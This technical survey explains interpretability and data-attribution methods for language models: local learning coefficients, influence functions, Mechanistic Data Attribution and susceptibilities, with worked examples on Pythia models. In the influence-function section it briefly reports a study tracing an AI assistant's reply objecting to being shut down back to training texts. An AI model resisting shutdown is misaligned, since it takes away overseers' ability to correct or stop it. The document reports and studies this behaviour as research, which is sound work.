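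Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients at one point remain a good guide to larger changes because current networks have more parameters than they need, which leaves wide flat regions around the trained weights. They note that a training method that packed computations more tightly might not leave such regions.

### Counting the directions that the loss constrains

Second derivatives can miss a constraint on a weight. If the loss rises as u⁴ when the weight u moves away from zero, its second derivative at u = 0 is zero, as it would be if u had no effect. The local learning coefficient (LLC) distinguishes these cases. It comes from singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's learning coefficient to the neighbourhood of a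 single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near the trained weights θ* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at θ*. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying the weights precisely enough to halve a small error therefore takes about λ more bits. A lower LLC means more parameter settings work almost equally well.

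Four losses with two weights show how this works.

- **u² + v².** The low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. Each weight contributes ½.
- **(u + v)².** Only the sum of the weights matters, so one can rise while the other falls. Within a fixed neighbourhood, the low-loss region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε and a length that hardly depends on ε. Its area is proportional to ε^½, so λ = ½.
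- **u⁴ + v².** The weight u can move as far as ε^¼ and v as far as ε^½. The area is proportional to ε^¾, so λ = ¾. The direction that rises as u⁴ adds ¼, although its second derivative is zero.
- **u²v⁴.** The loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the low-loss region surrounds two crossing lines. Lau and colleagues give λ = ¼ for this loss, although its Hessian at the crossing point is entirely zero.

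In an ordinary quadratic valley with d constrained directions, λ is d/2 no matter how steep the sides are, whereas K-FAC ranks directions by steepness.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate these volumes for a large network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, but a language model has millions or billions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the average rise in loss at randomly sampled nearby weights:

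λ̂ = nβ (E[L(θ)] − L(θ*)).

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/log n. The samples should follow a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²),

where γ controls how strongly the last term keeps them near the trained weights.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples by repeating the step

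θ ← θ − (η/2)[nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise,

using the gradient on a small batch and random noise with variance η. Each step costs about as much as an ordinary training step.

We can see why the estimate works by considering a single direction u in which the loss rises by ½hu². If we ignore γ, the samples of u have a variance of 1/(nβh), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any h. The same calculation gives ¼ for a loss of u⁴ and 0 for a weight that doesn't affect the loss.

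Restoring the pull towards θ* changes the contribution of a quadratic direction to

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

Directions with low curvature then count for less than they should. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for the Pythia models. With these settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes 0.25, and one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes about 0.005. This may partly explain why their estimates were only in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a problem they list as unsolved.

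Lau and colleagues found that the estimator closely matched the known theoretical values for deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear steps) with up to 100 million parameters. No such values exist for transformers, and SGLD is not guaranteed to converge on the right distribution. Its samples may also leave the neighbourhood being measured.

Urdshals and colleagues therefore looked for an independent check. They rounded the weights of Pythia models to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs tolerated less rounding, as the theory predicts, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² of 0.98 or more). However, the LLC and the sensitivity to rounding both rose during training, which could explain part of this correlation.

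### The refined coefficient

The LLC is one number for a whole network, so it cannot locate a component. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two restricted versions. The weight-refined LLC lets only the weights of one component vary and fixes the others at their trained values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. Researchers can combine the two, for example to measure how tightly the loss on computer code constrains the weights of one attention head.

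The refined LLCs of a network's parts do not always add up to the LLC of the whole network. For the loss (u + v)², each weight alone has an LLC of ½ because the other is held fixed and cannot compensate, but the pair also has an LLC of ½. For u² + v², each weight alone still has an LLC of ½, but the pair has an LLC of 1. Measuring heads one at a time therefore cannot show whether one of them could compensate for a change in another.

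Wang and colleagues, who found similar curves for heads of the same type, applied these measures to a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. At the end of training, the second-layer heads with the lowest values were those that follow simple rules, such as induction heads and a head that matches brackets. Heads that had memorised more multigrams (common sequences of tokens, which may have other tokens in between) had higher values.

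The model's two induction heads ended training with nearly the same weight-refined LLC, but one had a clearly higher value on code from GitHub. This suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. Ablations supported the idea, since removing this head did the most harm on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues then used the LLC to look for cooperation between layers. They trained a one-layer transformer and measured the LLCs of the larger model's heads on text that the one-layer model had generated. This text should contain only the simpler multigrams that one layer can learn. At first, the LLCs were similar to those on ordinary text. Later they fell, and the first layer's multigram heads had some of the largest drops. The researchers inferred that these heads were losing information about simple multigrams, although ablations showed that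 the heads still helped predict multigrams of some kind. These heads may have begun to supply information to the second layer.

Interventions on one pair of heads supported this explanation. After 8,500 training steps, ablating one first-layer head mostly affected multigrams other than closing brackets. By step 50,000, it affected closing brackets, as did ablating the second-layer bracket-matching head. The researchers then replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to the bracket-matching head. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. The bracket-matching head had therefore come to depend on the first layer for nested brackets. Wang and colleagues call the first-layer and second-layer multigram heads together the multigram circuit.

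The LLC helped show where to look for the circuit, and the interventions provided the evidence for it. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values. The theory behind the estimator assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a probability and updates it as data arrive. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. According to the theory, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the region around a solution is, apart from a constant that all solutions share and some smaller terms,

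nL + λ log n.

With enough data, the loss L has the most influence on which solution is more probable under the posterior. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable, by a factor of about n to the power of the difference in LLC. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, it is about a million times more probable. The theory also predicts sudden changes in which solution is most probable, and researchers use this to explain why learning proceeds in stages.

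Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope, so it may never reach the region that the posterior favours. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer the solutions with the most flat directions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that, even with a little noise added, the result can depend on the order of two limits. If the noise goes to zero first, training can stay in one valley forever, but if training time goes to infinity first, even a tiny amount of noise eventually lets it move between valleys.

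Defenders of the theory treat Bayesian learning as a simplified model of training. *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, a post from the research group Timaeus, describes how researchers replace gradient descent with Bayesian learning, use singular learning theory to derive predictions and measurements, and then test them on networks trained in the ordinary way. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the correspondence between Bayesian learning and gradient descent "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They argue that their experiments support it, because they used the posterior to derive changes to the training data, and those changes had the predicted effects under gradient descent.

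Theory also partly links training to sampling from a posterior. Training on small random batches is noisy, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes conditions under which this noise makes gradient descent approximate sampling from a flattened posterior. The steps and batches must be small, and the pattern of the noise must change slowly as the weights move. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. They conclude that if training settles into a steady local distribution, that distribution is effectively a flattened posterior adjusted for which regions are accessible. Training may stop before it reaches any steady state, so this condition may not hold.

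Experiments by Lau and colleagues are consistent with a preference for low LLCs. When they trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. But these settings could affect the LLC and accuracy for reasons unrelated to a posterior.

The dispute affects some uses of the LLC more than others. The volume of low-loss weight settings around a checkpoint is a property of the loss and does not depend on how training got there, so Wang and colleagues could compare heads even if gradient descent were nothing like Bayesian learning. But gradient descent does have to behave like Bayesian learning if the LLC is used to explain why the network learned one solution instead of another, or to predict which it will learn next.

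## Tracing a component to the training examples that built it

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains a component's weights, but it doesn't identify the training examples responsible. Influence functions estimate what each example contributes, using the curvature of the loss and the gradients of individual examples. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

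### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training has reached the weights θ* that minimise the average loss R(θ) over N examples. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε changes the quantity to be minimised to

R(θ) + εL(z, θ).

The minimum then moves to θ* + Δ. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.

The gradient of R was zero at θ*, and the Hessian H gives the rate at which it changes as the weights move, so the first term is about HΔ. The second is about εg, where g is the gradient of z at θ*. Solving HΔ + εg = 0 gives

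Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

Let f be any measurement that varies smoothly with the weights. Moving the weights by Δ changes f by about ∇f·Δ, and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z, f) = −∇fᵀH⁻¹g.

Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The vector −g is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides this push by the curvature, because the weights move less in directions that the other examples constrain more. The gradient ∇f converts this movement into a change in the measurement.

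Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has curvature 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A training example has loss gradient g = (−2, −1), and the measure f of the component has gradient ∇f = (1, 1). Upweighting the example by ε moves the minimum by ε(0.5, 2), so the example's influence on f is 2.5. The second weight accounts for four-fifths of that influence. A plain dot product of the two gradients, as in TracIn, ignores curvature and would attribute two-thirds of the effect to the first weight.

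### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The assumptions behind this derivation don't hold for neural networks. Some directions have zero curvature, so H has no inverse, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces H with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues (for language models, this is the Fisher matrix) and adds a small constant, the damping, to every eigenvalue.

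The resulting score estimates the effect of training the existing network a little more on z, while penalising changes to its weights and its other predictions, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. For this reason, Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits.

The matrix is also far too large to invert directly. Older methods approximate the product H⁻¹g with a procedure that often takes thousands of steps, each costing at least as much as a gradient. K-FAC is cheaper, but it treats the output gradient e and the input x as independent, so its curvature along a direction uvᵀ is E[(u·e)²] times E[(v·x)²]. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as

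E[(u·e)²(v·x)²].

Suppose each square equals 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half. K-FAC multiplies their averages, 1 and 1, and gets 1. The correct value is the average of their products, which is 2 (the average of 4 and 0) if the squares are large on the same tokens and 0 if they are large on different tokens.

Once researchers know the curvatures, they can write ∇f in terms of these directions and divide each part by its curvature plus the damping. They do this once, then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of every training example. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they included only the MLP weights. In one test, they traced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts mostly shared words with the reply. For the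 largest model, the top text was a passage from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. These results link a behaviour to training texts but don't identify a component that produces it.

### Mechanistic Data Attribution

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) adapts the formula to single components. It uses an f that measures what one component does, instead of the loss on a test example, and computes the gradients and curvature only for that component's weights.

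They first locate the component by static analysis, using the attention test on repeated random tokens to find induction heads. They then choose a probe to serve as f. For an induction head, the probe is how much the head's output directly raises the logit (the network's score for a token before conversion to probabilities) of the token it should copy. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the preceding token.

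The probe determines which weights to use. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. For previous-token heads, Chen and colleagues used only the query and key matrices, which they treated as one block because the two interact strongly. For induction heads, they also calculated influence through the value and output matrices and added the results.

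They applied the method to Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, which they retrained from scratch to get more frequent checkpoints. For each head, they scored only training sequences from the period in which it formed, such as steps 1,000 to 1,999 for induction in the smallest model. They scored every sequence in that period, between 0.7 and 1.2 million per head.

### Retraining with altered data

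To check the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the models. In some runs they ignored the gradients of the most influential sequences, usually about a tenth of those scored, and in others they inserted extra copies of those sequences. Ignoring the gradients delayed or suppressed both kinds of head at all four model sizes, and inserting copies made them form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random sequences had little effect.

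The top sequences were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX, database rows, XML files with long, nearly identical colour codes, and meaningless strings of repeated letters. To test whether any repetitive text would have worked as well, the researchers built a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and matched it for domain and entropy. The control set was less effective than the sequences chosen by influence. A probe that measured only the head's attention also selected less effective sequences than the full probe did.

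A language model then extracted patterns from the 2,000 most influential sequences for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs that generate new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16% at every model size. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, but patterns from the model's own top sequences raised it by only 2.6%. The structure of the text therefore seems to matter more than its content.

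Similar training data influenced different induction heads. In the smallest model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their most influential sequences with one another and far fewer with three other heads. Sequences selected for one induction head had roughly ten times as much influence on the other induction heads as on most non-induction heads. Retraining with those sequences also changed the other induction heads.

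In-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured by comparing the loss late in a text with the loss near its start, changed along with the induction heads. It improved when they repeated the influential sequences in training and worsened when they deleted them. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. The retraining shows that the data affected both the heads and in-context learning. But deleting a sequence changes what the whole network learns, so repetitive text could improve in-context learning partly through other components. Ablating the heads isolates their contribution better than changing the data does.

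Influence scores do not always predict the effect of deletion this well. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a 160-million-parameter Pythia model less toxic. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed only the relevant tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. Chen and colleagues scored whole sequences of 2,048 tokens, so their rankings could contain similar noise.

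### Examples that set the pace

Other results from Chen and colleagues suggest that many training examples, not just a few special ones, build an induction head. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers deleted the influential sequences or repeated them. The top tenth of the sequences with positive influence accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, which means much of it came from ordinary text.

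Influential sequences were spread evenly over the period in which the head formed, even though its induction score rose sharply. This means a sudden supply of useful text did not trigger the head either. The researchers replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later in training, and all the replacements worked better than random text. When they ignored a random 95% of the examples in the period, the score still rose noticeably.

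Chen and colleagues conclude that the network gradually accumulates a signal present throughout its training data, and that the influential sequences contain more of it. LaTeX and XML mainly determined how soon the induction heads formed, so it would be misleading to say they created the heads. A component that stores a rare fact may depend on far fewer examples, but the retraining tests covered only two kinds of head, both of which much ordinary text can help train.

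Following one head can also be misleading in larger models. In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the data shifted each head's induction score by at most about 0.1, and most heads changed in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose. A researcher watching only that head might wrongly conclude that the mechanism had weakened, although other heads had taken it over.

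The scores also leave out indirect effects. Text that strengthens a previous-token head makes the later induction head more useful, but this effect passes through weights that the induction head's score excludes. The researchers considered adding up influence along the whole path but decided against it because the total would not show which head a sequence had affected directly.

### Could shared influence locate components?

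Mechanistic Data Attribution requires someone to find a head and know its function before scoring any data. Since the top training examples for different induction heads overlap, one could instead score the data separately for every head and group the heads with similar top examples. The induction heads in the smallest Pythia model would probably form a group.

However, the scores depend on the probe, and choosing a probe for induction already assumes that some heads perform induction. One could instead use the ordinary loss for every head. The method would then work much like the co-updating methods, comparing the gradients that the same examples produce in different parts of the network, but with a correction for curvature. Like them, it would tend to group examples that have the same next token.

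Grouping heads by the training examples that most influenced them, like grouping them by local learning coefficient, could also separate the parts of a circuit. The previous-token head might have different influential examples from the induction heads, since knowing the previous token helps with many predictions that involve no repetition. Chen and colleagues traced both kinds of head but compared induction heads only with one another and with three arbitrarily chosen heads. A fairer test would group all the heads by their influential examples without knowing their functions, then ablate each group to see whether it performs a single computation.

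*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does not require knowing a circuit in advance. It describes a behaviour with learned rules over sparse autoencoder features and attributes those rules to training data. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour and train the autoencoder on the network's activations, so the method also starts from static analysis.

### How influence changes during training

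The classical formula uses only the final weights, so it gives two identical examples the same score even if the network saw one at the start of training and the other at the end. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead estimate what would have happened if one training step had left out an example and all later steps had used the same data as before. For an example with gradient g at step s, the estimated rise in the final loss on a test example is

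η_s ∇ℓᵀ(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g,

where ∇ℓ is the test example's gradient at the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and η and H are the step size and Hessian at each step. Each bracket shows how much of the original change survives a later step. In a direction with a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, a tenth of the change disappears at every step, leaving about 12% after 20 steps. In a flat direction, it all remains. Later examples that teach the same thing increase the curvature in the relevant directions and so reduce the influence of earlier ones.

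In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long period, and then gradually rose again. In a separate test, selecting useful data only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each training example moved the weights towards their final values. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, this contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. The share of examples that moved the weights away from their final values rose from about 1% or less before step 70,000 to 8–10% near the end. Across 18 training runs, literature tended to contribute more early in training, while science and technology texts contributed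 more later.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Weights can move a long way without much effect on the loss, as happened with weight decay in Xu's experiments. Nishida and colleagues also had to treat all the steps between two checkpoints as if they started from the same weights. In the smallest model, this approximation correlated at 0.95 with the exact values late in training but only 0.62 early on, so their early results are less certain.

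An example can even change from helpful to harmful. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to associate animals and plants with their properties. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. The "dog" example helped it learn about sparrows during the first stage and hindered it during the second. Removing "dog" for 100 passes through the data slowed learning about cats if done around pass 3,000 but helped if done around pass 6,000. TracIn adds up an example's effects over training, so opposite effects like these could cancel out and make an important example appear irrelevant.

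Lee and colleagues also tested how the timing of training data affects the formation of induction heads, using a Bayesian relative of influence functions to track how tokens in repeated patterns affected one another. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In each run, they gave tokens in repeated patterns four times their usual weight for a different stretch of 500 steps. Without this extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Starting it at step 0 or step 1,000 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Starting it at step 2,000 made little difference to when they formed, and starting it at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Because the runs shared the same starting weights, the experiment doesn't measure how much these times vary between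 random seeds.

Chen and colleagues found that influential sequences from any part of the formation period worked equally well, but they always used the replacement sequences at the same steps. Lee and colleagues instead changed when the network received the extra training. Both results can hold if the same kind of text is useful throughout the formation period but harmful when emphasised too early. In that case, a list of influential examples shows what kind of text helps a component form, but finding out when to use it requires repeated measurements during training.

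## Measuring how components respond to shifts in the training data

Researchers can also measure how every head responds to the same small shift in the data, instead of tracing one head to its training examples. Members of Timaeus do this with a measure called susceptibility. In the earlier text that repeats the name "Marisol Quint", susceptibility estimates how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more cases of "Quint" in that context.

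### The covariance formula

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of susceptibility from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how much a material's magnetisation changes in response to a small change in the surrounding field. The method starts from the same distribution of nearby, low-loss weight settings that researchers use to estimate the LLC.

Suppose that a small share h of the training data now comes from other text. The loss changes from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the other text minus the loss on the original data. Settings that do well on the other text become more probable, so the average of any measurement φ also shifts. The susceptibility of φ is the rate of this shift at h = 0, divided by nβ, which controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss:

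χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The angle brackets stand for an average over the distribution of weight settings. The covariance appears because shifting the data multiplies the probability of each setting by about 1 − nβh(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩). Settings with high ΔL lose probability, so if φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. The covariance depends only on the original distribution, so researchers can estimate the response to thousands of shifts from the same samples without retraining the network.

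For a component C and a token y in context x, the formula becomes

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Here φ_C is the rise in the average loss when only the weights of C move, and ℓ_xy is the loss on token y in context x. The formula subtracts L because giving one token more weight gives everything else slightly less.

Suppose that four sampled settings of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In the same four settings, the loss on one token exceeds the average loss by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The covariance between these two sets of values is 0.025, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.025. For a second token, the excesses in the same settings are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a susceptibility of +0.0125.

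Changes that damage the head's overall performance also make the first token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. The same changes make the second token easier to predict, which suggests that the head makes it harder to predict. Baker and colleagues call the first case "expression" and the second "suppression". They apply these labels after subtracting each head's average susceptibility, so a head expresses or suppresses a token only relative to other tokens. In a preliminary check, they found no simple relation between this kind of suppression and the suppression that other researchers measure from a component's direct effect on the logits.

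The formula, like the theory behind the LLC, describes a Bayesian learner, not continued training. Truong (2026) points out in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that the formula therefore involves no repeated training runs that could show whether a response is reproducible.

### Estimating the responses

Baker and colleagues drew the samples with SGLD. For each head, they ran four chains of 100 draws, varying only that head's weights, and recorded the loss on every token of interest at each draw. Sampling all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

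The estimate differs from an ordinary covariance only in that its averages come from two kinds of runs. The averages that involve φ_C come from runs in which only the head's weights move, but the separate average of ℓ_xy − L comes from runs in which all the weights move. That separate average is the same for every head, so it adds a common pattern to all their responses.

The same kind of covariance can relate two examples instead of a component and an example. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the loss on a test example as φ. This gives a Bayesian version of the influence function that doesn't require inverting the Hessian and, to a first approximation, equals the classical formula with damping. When they retrained an image classifier on random subsets of its data, the Bayesian scores predicted the resulting losses about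 as well as EK-FAC did. The scores did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights of language models. For a small number of test examples, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they timed. It also scores individual tokens, and in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

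Sampling is also the main weakness of susceptibilities. Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples close enough to the checkpoint to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect on where the samples fell.

### The response matrix

Researchers collect the susceptibilities in a response matrix, with a row for each token or kind of text and a column for each component. The following invented example has two rows and two columns.

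| | Induction head | Multigram head |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | 4 | 6 |
| Word endings | 6 | 4 |

Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into two parts, one in which every entry is 5 and one with the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their singular values are 10 and 2, so the first part accounts for 96% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

Each part pairs a pattern in the data with a group of heads. The first part shows only that both heads respond the same way to both kinds of text. The second pairs the difference between repeated phrases and word endings with the difference between the two heads. Its entry for the induction head on repeated phrases is −1, which indicates expression, although the original entry was +4. Researchers who look only at the signs of the original entries can therefore miss interesting structure in a small part of the matrix.

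### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested this approach on the 3-million-parameter, two-layer transformer in which researchers had already identified induction and multigram heads using refined LLCs and ablations. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents and legal opinions, and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately.

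The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads contributed to it almost equally. It mainly separated the ends of words from spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model divides text into words. Part of this component may instead come from the average that the estimator shares between heads.

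The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the known groups of heads. In the second layer, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, it separated two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token, all of which contribute to induction in this model, from the other five heads. In both layers, the heads involved in induction tended to express repeated sequences more and word endings less than the other heads did. The same division appeared in four models trained from different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence, despite the small share of the variance.

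Grouping heads by their LLC curves might have split this circuit, but here the previous-token heads and the induction heads were associated with the same pattern in the text. A person still had to notice the connection between the layers. When the researchers later analysed all 16 heads together, the second component mostly separated the two layers, and the induction circuit's heads stood out only among the heads in their own layer.

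The responses also depended on context. For one induction head, slashes in web addresses had mostly positive susceptibilities, while those in phrases such as "and/or" had mostly negative ones.

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablations for two heads and two kinds of text. For individual tokens, a head's susceptibility barely correlated with the change in loss when they removed the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information. It could also mean that a susceptibility is a poor guide to whether a particular prediction depends on a head, even though the overall pattern of responses recovered groups that ablations had found.

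### Following the responses through training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model's responses at four points in training. Each of 260,000 tokens had a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers plotted these lists with UMAP, which places tokens with similar lists close together in two or three dimensions but can distort larger distances.

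The plot was long and thin because one component accounted for most of the variance. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads were forming, it grew thicker as repeated sequences moved away from other tokens. The second component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the thickening was not just an artefact of UMAP.

The researchers also unexpectedly found that spaces following other spaces formed a separate group, which they called the spacing fin. Tokens further out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, some of them hundreds long. The heads' average responses also changed steadily with the length of the run, a result that does not depend on the plot. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly using many heads, but they do not know how it would work.

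Heads could also produce this pattern without counting, by responding to how predictable a space is. The longer a run of spaces is, the more likely another space may be. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare runs of different lengths that are equally likely to be followed by another space, then ablate the heads that respond most. The fin may also be prominent partly because the model's small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens makes individual space tokens unusually common.

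All four random seeds produced plots with a similar overall arrangement and a spacing fin, even though different heads performed induction in each model. The fin developed differently in two of the models, where a group of spacing tokens first broke away from the rest of the plot. The researchers have not found out why.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. It measured the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. Standardising each component's responses and then subtracting each token's average across components removed most of the uniform pattern that had dominated the smaller model.

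The clustering method connected each token to the 45 others with the most similar responses, then looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's connections that lead outside it. Starting from a random token, the algorithm found the best-separated group nearby, removed it and started again from another token. It discarded groups with fewer than 20 tokens and regions of the graph with no clear boundary.

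The algorithm found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens, which leaves about 36% of the tokens outside any cluster. Some clusters separated different uses of one token. Asterisks that meant multiplication were in a different cluster from those that marked italics, as were opening brackets in f(x) from those that introduced multiple-choice options. Other clusters combined different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model labelled each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of the examples.

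These results go further than those of Quanta Discovery from Gradients, where most clusters contained only one next token. But many of the new clusters also contain only one next token, including a cluster for the exponent 2.

With nβ = 3 and γ = 300, a direction must have a curvature of 100 before the loss constrains it as strongly as the pull towards the checkpoint does. In much flatter directions, the samples are close to random noise. To test whether the loss matters at all, Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with random noise alone. They found 288 clusters instead of 510, and the responses of different components were more alike. The clusters no longer separated opening quotation marks from closing ones. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, but random changes to the weights reveal a good deal of structure without it.

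The researchers also checked whether the clusters existed in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the groups of tokens from the smallest model and measured their conductance using the larger models' responses. It was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups, so tokens in a cluster tended to stay close together in the larger models. Random groups are an easy comparison, however, because tokens that share a next token might stay together even if the models processed them differently.

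When the researchers searched the larger models for new clusters, they found only 241 to 358 in each. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the decline probably reflects the limits of the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances between lists of responses become less reliable as the lists get longer.

### Why clusters should form

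Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with modes, which are patterns in how contexts and next tokens go together in the training data. The modes come from the singular value decomposition of a table with a column for each possible context and a row for each possible next token, where each cell holds the probability of that token in that context.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, there are three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop.

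| Next token | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| New line | 0 | 1 | ½ |

This table has two modes. The first averages all three contexts and both next tokens with equal weight. The second contrasts capitalised words after context A with new lines after context B. Context C has zero weight in the second mode because both tokens are equally likely to follow it.

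The list of susceptibilities for a token y in context x is a sum over modes,

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄.

The index α labels a pattern in the contexts, and β labels a pattern in the next tokens. The number s_αβ(xy) depends only on the data and measures how strongly this example follows the two patterns. The list χ_αβ contains each component's response to that pair of patterns and depends on the network. The last term, χ̄, is the same for every token and makes the average response zero.

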